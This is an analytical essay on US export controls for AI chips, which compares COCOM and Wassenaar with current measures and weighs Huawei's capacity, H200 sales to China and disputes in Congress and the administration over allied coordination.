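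Washington also depends on allied suppliers, who have to turn down sales of their own. Western governments spent 45 years holding such a group together during the Cold War.

### COCOM's unanimity rule

In November 1949 the United States and several Western European governments agreed to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and later to China. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and each member carried out its decisions through its own export laws.

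COCOM kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the committee for an exception, and any member could veto it. The United States could therefore block the sale of a Japanese machine tool or a French computer, and Japan and France could block American sales. For less sensitive items, a government could approve the sale itself and report it.

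In COCOM's early years, American aid helped hold the group together. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods. But Western Europe traded more with the East than the United States did and wanted a shorter embargo list, and members cut the list sharply in 1954. In 1957 Britain stopped applying COCOM's stricter rules for China, and most other members followed.

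Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) ties COCOM's strength to America's own conduct. During the détente of the 1970s, American companies wanted orders from the Eastern bloc, and by the end of the decade the United States was requesting more exceptions than any other member. That made it harder to ask others for restraint. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. The next year he tried to stop European companies, including those using American designs under license, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honor the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within five months.

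Rewards worked better with countries outside COCOM. From the mid-1980s, the United States offered easier licensing to nonmembers such as Switzerland and Finland if they adopted comparable controls. This was a fairly pure case of controlled diffusion, and it closed routes that Soviet buyers could have used to get around COCOM.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The best-known breach of COCOM's rules began in 1981. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. COCOM prohibited the sale of machines this precise, so Toshiba Machine described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. Smoother propellers make submarines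 quieter and therefore harder to find.

A former employee of the trading company that had arranged Toshiba Machine's sale, not an inspector, reported it in a letter to COCOM in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and did not pursue the matter until American officials brought more evidence. Police arrested two employees in May 1987, about six years after the contract.

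The response was severe once it came. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, raised the maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five, and hired more licensing staff. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm. In 1988 Congress imposed a three-year ban on imports from the two companies directly involved and barred their parent companies from US government contracts.

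The military damage from the sale is hard to establish, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines were in use, and Norwegian investigators found that companies in other COCOM countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. The sale is clearer evidence about enforcement. Japan had written COCOM's list into its own law, so it could prosecute Japanese offenders at home.

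Washington cannot rely on Singapore to enforce U.S. export controls on the AI chips that reached Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider suspected of smuggling. Singapore's police are investigating the company but say Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing for as long as COCOM lasted, although central planning would have held it back anyway. Export controls also cost members money. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the American economy had lost $9.3 billion to them in 1985.

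### From COCOM to Wassenaar

COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments wanted Russia as a partner and dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994, before agreeing on a replacement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42, including Russia but not China. Members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. If one member refuses a sale, another may still approve it and has only to tell the others. Members of COCOM, the arrangement's predecessor, also needed consensus on their lists, but they could veto each other's sales.

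That became a serious weakness after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Other members wanted to use the lists against Russia, but Russia blocked most of the important additions.

From 2023 some members, including Spain, France, Britain, Canada and Japan, bypassed the deadlock by adopting nearly identical national controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and other new technologies. In September 2024 BIS did the same, and it waived the new licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The European Union added the items the deadlock had blocked to its common list in 2025. Like-minded governments can therefore still update their rules without Russia. But no committee lets one government stop another's sale, and each government can repeal its own rules at any time.

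### The allied companies behind an AI chip

The United States introduced its controls on AI chips in October 2022 without first agreeing on them with a group like COCOM. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby interviewed Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council when the Biden administration designed the controls. McGuire says the leverage comes more from chipmaking equipment than from chips. Five companies produce most of the advanced machinery: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. He considers it impossible to remove American technology from this supply chain, which keeps foreign-made chips within reach of American rules.

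The United States and its foreign suppliers depend on each other. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips. Those chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

The Dutch government has withheld ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China since 2019. In 2023, after months of talks with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted less advanced equipment. Both governments still allow many sales. Eastland reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

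In December 2025 the State Department started Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the whole supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands took part in the launch without signing, and Taiwan attended as a guest. Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Members pledge to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, invest together, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern".

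| Arrangement | Who decides on a sale | What a member gives up |
|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949–1994 | The seller's government, subject to any member's veto | Control over its own sales of listed goods |
| Wassenaar, since 1996 | The seller's government | Some secrecy about its refusals and sales |
| Parallel controls, since 2023 | The seller's government | Sales that its own new rules prohibit |
| Pax Silica, since 2025 | The seller's government | Nothing that is legally binding |

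Pax Silica has no control list and no procedure for judging whether a member has kept its promises. Signing has not protected members from American controls. In November 2026 a BIS rule placed Singapore among the five countries that need licences for advanced chips. The rule also lets chip designers in most allied countries qualify as "authorized", which makes it easier for factories to hand over their chips. Israeli designers cannot qualify, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for those without separate approval. A government deciding whether to join can see that Singapore and Israel, two of the seven first signatories, got worse terms within a year.

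### How many chips China can make

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against new export controls, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips within China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the same period of 2025. The article gives no source. Its 2025 figure also seems inconsistent with the forecast that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress in June 2025, that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. American officials may have underestimated Huawei, or the article's figure may include weaker models and chips built from old stock. Huawei had apparently obtained more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) through a Chinese customer of TSMC before TSMC cut that customer off in 2024.

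Huawei's Ascend 910C has, on paper, about four-fifths of the computing power of an H100. If Huawei ships 1.14 million chips in 2026, twice the half-year figure, and all match the 910C, they would equal about 900,000 H100s. That is three-quarters of the computing power China had from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. But McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions about its factories.

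McGuire also expects the quality gap to grow. He estimates that Nvidia's best chip now has about five times the performance of Huawei's, and that it will have 17 times the performance in two years, based on Huawei's published plans.

Manufacturing is one reason. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine circuits in several passes, which adds defects. In a simple model, the share of chips that work is:

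yield = e^(−D × area)

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter. With D at 0.2, about 82 percent of phone chips of one square centimeter would work, but only 30 percent of AI chips of six square centimeters. Fewer large chips fit on a wafer as well. A wafer with 700 square centimeters of usable space would yield about 570 working phone chips or 35 working AI chips. This is why McGuire is not impressed when people cite Huawei's return to the phone market as proof that the controls have failed.

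Memory is another limit. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are still trying to match the memory that Korean companies make.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. In 2025 it introduced a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs with more total computing power than Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips, although it used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra consumption may be tolerable. McGuire agrees that linking weaker chips works in a data center, but he argues that Huawei cannot make enough of them.

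These shortages also limit exports. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Chinese customers want more computing power than they can get, so every chip Huawei exports leaves fewer for Chinese developers. A government that rejects American terms in 2026 may find Huawei has little to sell. But Huawei could change that without matching Nvidia's total output. Fifty thousand chips a year, less than 5 percent of Huawei's apparent production, would fill several large foreign data centers.

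### American sales to China

Washington's own policy on selling chips to China changed direction several times in 20 months.

| Date | Decision in the United States | Response or result in China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Companies rent more chips abroad |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 | Regulators question Nvidia about security and discourage purchases |
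| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved customers | Officials hold back import approval |
| July 2026 | More Chinese buyers have licences | Deliveries remain negligible |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 and related chips | About 600,000 H200s reportedly wait in Hong Kong |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, which makes it over six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure BIS uses. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* sets out the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which meant importing them first and paying a 25 percent tariff. Buyers had to follow export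 compliance procedures, and exports could not reduce the supply to American customers.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records described in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The approvals covered several Nvidia and AMD models. If the chips were on average as powerful as an H100, their combined computing power would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of all the AI computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

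Few of the H200s licensed for sale to China arrived, which Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, attributes to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. By autumn, Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials worried about depending on American technology. They reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, to be used for training models, while pushing companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

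Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Two anonymous people put the stockpile in Hong Kong at 600,000 chips. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, they would have averaged $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Unless the number is too high, most of the chips must have been sold in another period or remain unsold.

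Chinese companies still wanted the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in late October, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no such licence.

### Commerce against Treasury

The dispute over Megaspeed exposed a split inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had joined the Treasury in wanting the company blacklisted. The Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) calls his criticism of Commerce an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly resisted because he feared a new trade dispute with China. Commerce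 denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick about the case in the White House.

Lutnick's reported fear had some basis. In late 2025 China had threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Washington had suspended one of its export rules for a year as part of a truce. That gave partners reason to wonder whether Washington would bargain away other export controls to secure its mineral supply.

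A few days after Bessent's remarks, BIS published its remote-access rule and attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way and thought the quarrel sent an ambiguous signal to companies, allies and China. This makes things harder for a data center company in Malaysia, because the agency that will decide on its licence has publicly distanced itself from the rule.

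### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

Congress is trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. In early December 2026, its leaders agreed to include two more bills in the annual defense bill, in addition to the Chip Security Act, but none of the three had become law by then.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As introduced in the House, it would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain weaker chips, and Congress could block the licence with a joint resolution. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress may struggle to block a licence,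 because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The 18-month ban would bind the administration more firmly, since the president could not reverse it with a new regulation.

The MATCH Act would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Allied companies that kept selling would face wider American controls on their own products, which rely on American parts and technology.

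This repeats the method that failed in the pipeline dispute of 1982, with two differences. ASML depends on American parts more heavily than European turbine makers did, so defying Washington would hurt it much more. And if both bills pass, Washington will be giving up its own best chip sales to China while asking the Netherlands and Japan to make a sacrifice. In the autumn of 2026, with Nvidia shipping H200s to China under licence, Dutch officials could fairly have asked why ASML should lose a fifth of its revenue. The bill would still remove the choice that COCOM members had. A government that gives in to pressure has less reason to enforce a control than one that agreed to it, and it may do the minimum and encourage its companies to replace their American parts.

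In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed an earlier chip bill from the defense package. The 2026 bills got further after the Megaspeed scandal weakened Nvidia's standing in Washington. This suggests that support for them could fade once the scandal is out of the news.

### Controls as a cause of competition

Critics believe restrictions create rival suppliers and so end American leverage. One of them, who wrote the Townhall article, voted in Congress for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. European companies responded by selling satellites without American parts, which they advertised as "ITAR-free" after the name of the American regulations. Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed about 15 years later. The episode is a warning, but Europe already had a satellite industry in 1998, and building a substitute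 for Nvidia, TSMC and ASML together is much harder. Even the leading seller of "ITAR-free" satellites later discovered that its products contained controlled American components.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critical paper from early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers how middle-group countries would react to their caps. Most people assumed these countries would either try to join the first group or turn to China. CSIS adds a "Third Way", in which several of them build a modest AI industry of their own that is good enough for most purposes. Washington would then lose control gradually, without open rebellion. The Framework's exemption for open-weight models also gave these countries a reason to build on open models, many of them Chinese. CSIS calculated that a national cap of 50,000 H100s would have equaled only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s,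 so the pressure to find an alternative would have grown with each new generation of chips.

BIS never enforced the caps, so nobody knows whether the third way would have appeared. CSIS accepted that the caps might be worth the resentment if transformative AI were only two or three years away.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) puts more weight on Washington's inconsistency. The Trump administration had loosened controls while Congress worked to tighten them, and companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan could not plan around either. The British think tank recommends that middle powers diversify their AI suppliers across friendly countries. Like Horowitz and Kahn, it doubts that chips are a permanent bottleneck, and it also wants controls on cloud services and the use of models. BIS adopted a version of the cloud controls in November.

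A government can hedge against losing access to an AI model much more easily than against losing a chip supplier. It can download a second model in an afternoon, and the order that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave many governments a reason to. But a group of countries following the third way would still have to buy most of its processors from Nvidia or another customer of TSMC, so Washington would keep much of its leverage over them.

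Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defends the H200 sales by arguing that AI progress had leveled off by February 2026. Two months later, UK AISI measured a large jump in cyber capability in Claude Mythos Preview, which counts heavily against that premise. Brookings also points out that the Chinese company Zhipu built a capable coding model, GLM-5, entirely on Chinese chips, and this point does not depend on whether progress had leveled off.

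### Controls as a limit that still binds

Defenders reply that China decided to build its own chip industry long before 2022. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. If Beijing was going to replace American chips anyway, selling more of them would have helped Chinese AI companies in the meantime without saving Nvidia's market.

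McGuire says Chinese executives describe a shortage of computing power as their main constraint. DeepSeek's strong model of early 2025 did not surprise him, because developers could still train a good model with relatively few chips at the time. He expects the controls to hurt more as training runs grow. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to finish a leading training run in a reasonable time, unless it can import more.

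Earlier figures make McGuire's date plausible if the old pace of growth continues and Chinese supply grows slowly. If the largest runs keep doubling every six months, the 162,000 H100s needed for a leading run will become 2.6 million two years later. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese companies together, and each developer has only part of that total. McGuire's date will be too early if developers find ways to improve models without such large runs.

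Mallaby accepts that the chip shortage is real but questions what it has achieved. If Chinese models are only three to six months behind, he argues, the country that puts AI to work faster may gain more than the one with the better model. He also regrets that the controls closed off a path Washington might have taken in 2022, which was to treat China as a fellow supplier with its own interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which counted the Soviet Union among its founders, is a precedent for this approach, because a rival inside the group has less reason to undercut it.

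McGuire says officials considered a supplier agreement with China and rejected it. They thought Chinese leaders saw arms control as a trick that had helped America defeat the Soviet Union, and they considered joint management with China riskier than a clear American lead. The choice affects how long the arrangement can last, because a lead has to be renewed with every generation of chips. An agreement with China would not depend on a lead, but there is no proof that Beijing would have accepted or kept it.

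### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The Export Control Reform Act already requires American officials to weigh part of this question. When they control an emerging technology, they must consider its development abroad, how the controls affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls limit the technology's spread (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The record up to early December 2026 partly answers these questions.

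| Evidence | If controls mainly create rivals | If supply limits mainly bind | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Nvidia chips on China's unofficial market | Falls as Chinese substitutes improve | Stays high | H200 servers tripled in price in a year |
| China's reaction when Washington loosens | Beijing lets companies return to Nvidia | Beijing keeps favoring Chinese chips | Beijing held back most H200s |
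| Gap between the best chips | Narrows | Widens | McGuire expects it to widen |
| Large training runs on Chinese chips | Become common | Stay rare and behind the leaders | GLM-5 is one capable example |
| Huawei's sales in third countries | Grow fastest where American terms are strictest | Stay small everywhere | Few confirmed sales |

On balance, the table favors the defenders for now, but its first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Beijing's import limits helped push up the price of the H200, so the increase does not measure the effect of American controls alone. Beijing may have refused to return to Nvidia because it wanted independence all along, or because it learned from American restrictions, on Huawei since 2019 and on AI chips since 2022, that it could not rely on American supply. China's chip fund is consistent with both explanations, since it began in 2014, before these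 restrictions, and raised its largest amount, 344 billion yuan, in 2024, after they took effect.

Third countries offer a cleaner test of whether strict terms drive partners to Chinese suppliers, because Beijing does not control what they buy. Non-American companies in the five countries named in BIS's November rule now need licences for advanced chips, while companies in comparable countries such as the Philippines and Chile do not. If strict terms do drive partners away, orders for Huawei's chips should grow faster in those five countries than in the others over the next two or three years. BIS picked the five because it suspected diversion there, so some difference would be expected anyway, and an observer would need to know what each country was buying before the rule. The test also works only if Huawei has chips to sell. If it does, and Malaysian companies still wait for an American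 licence, they consider American chips worth the commitments.
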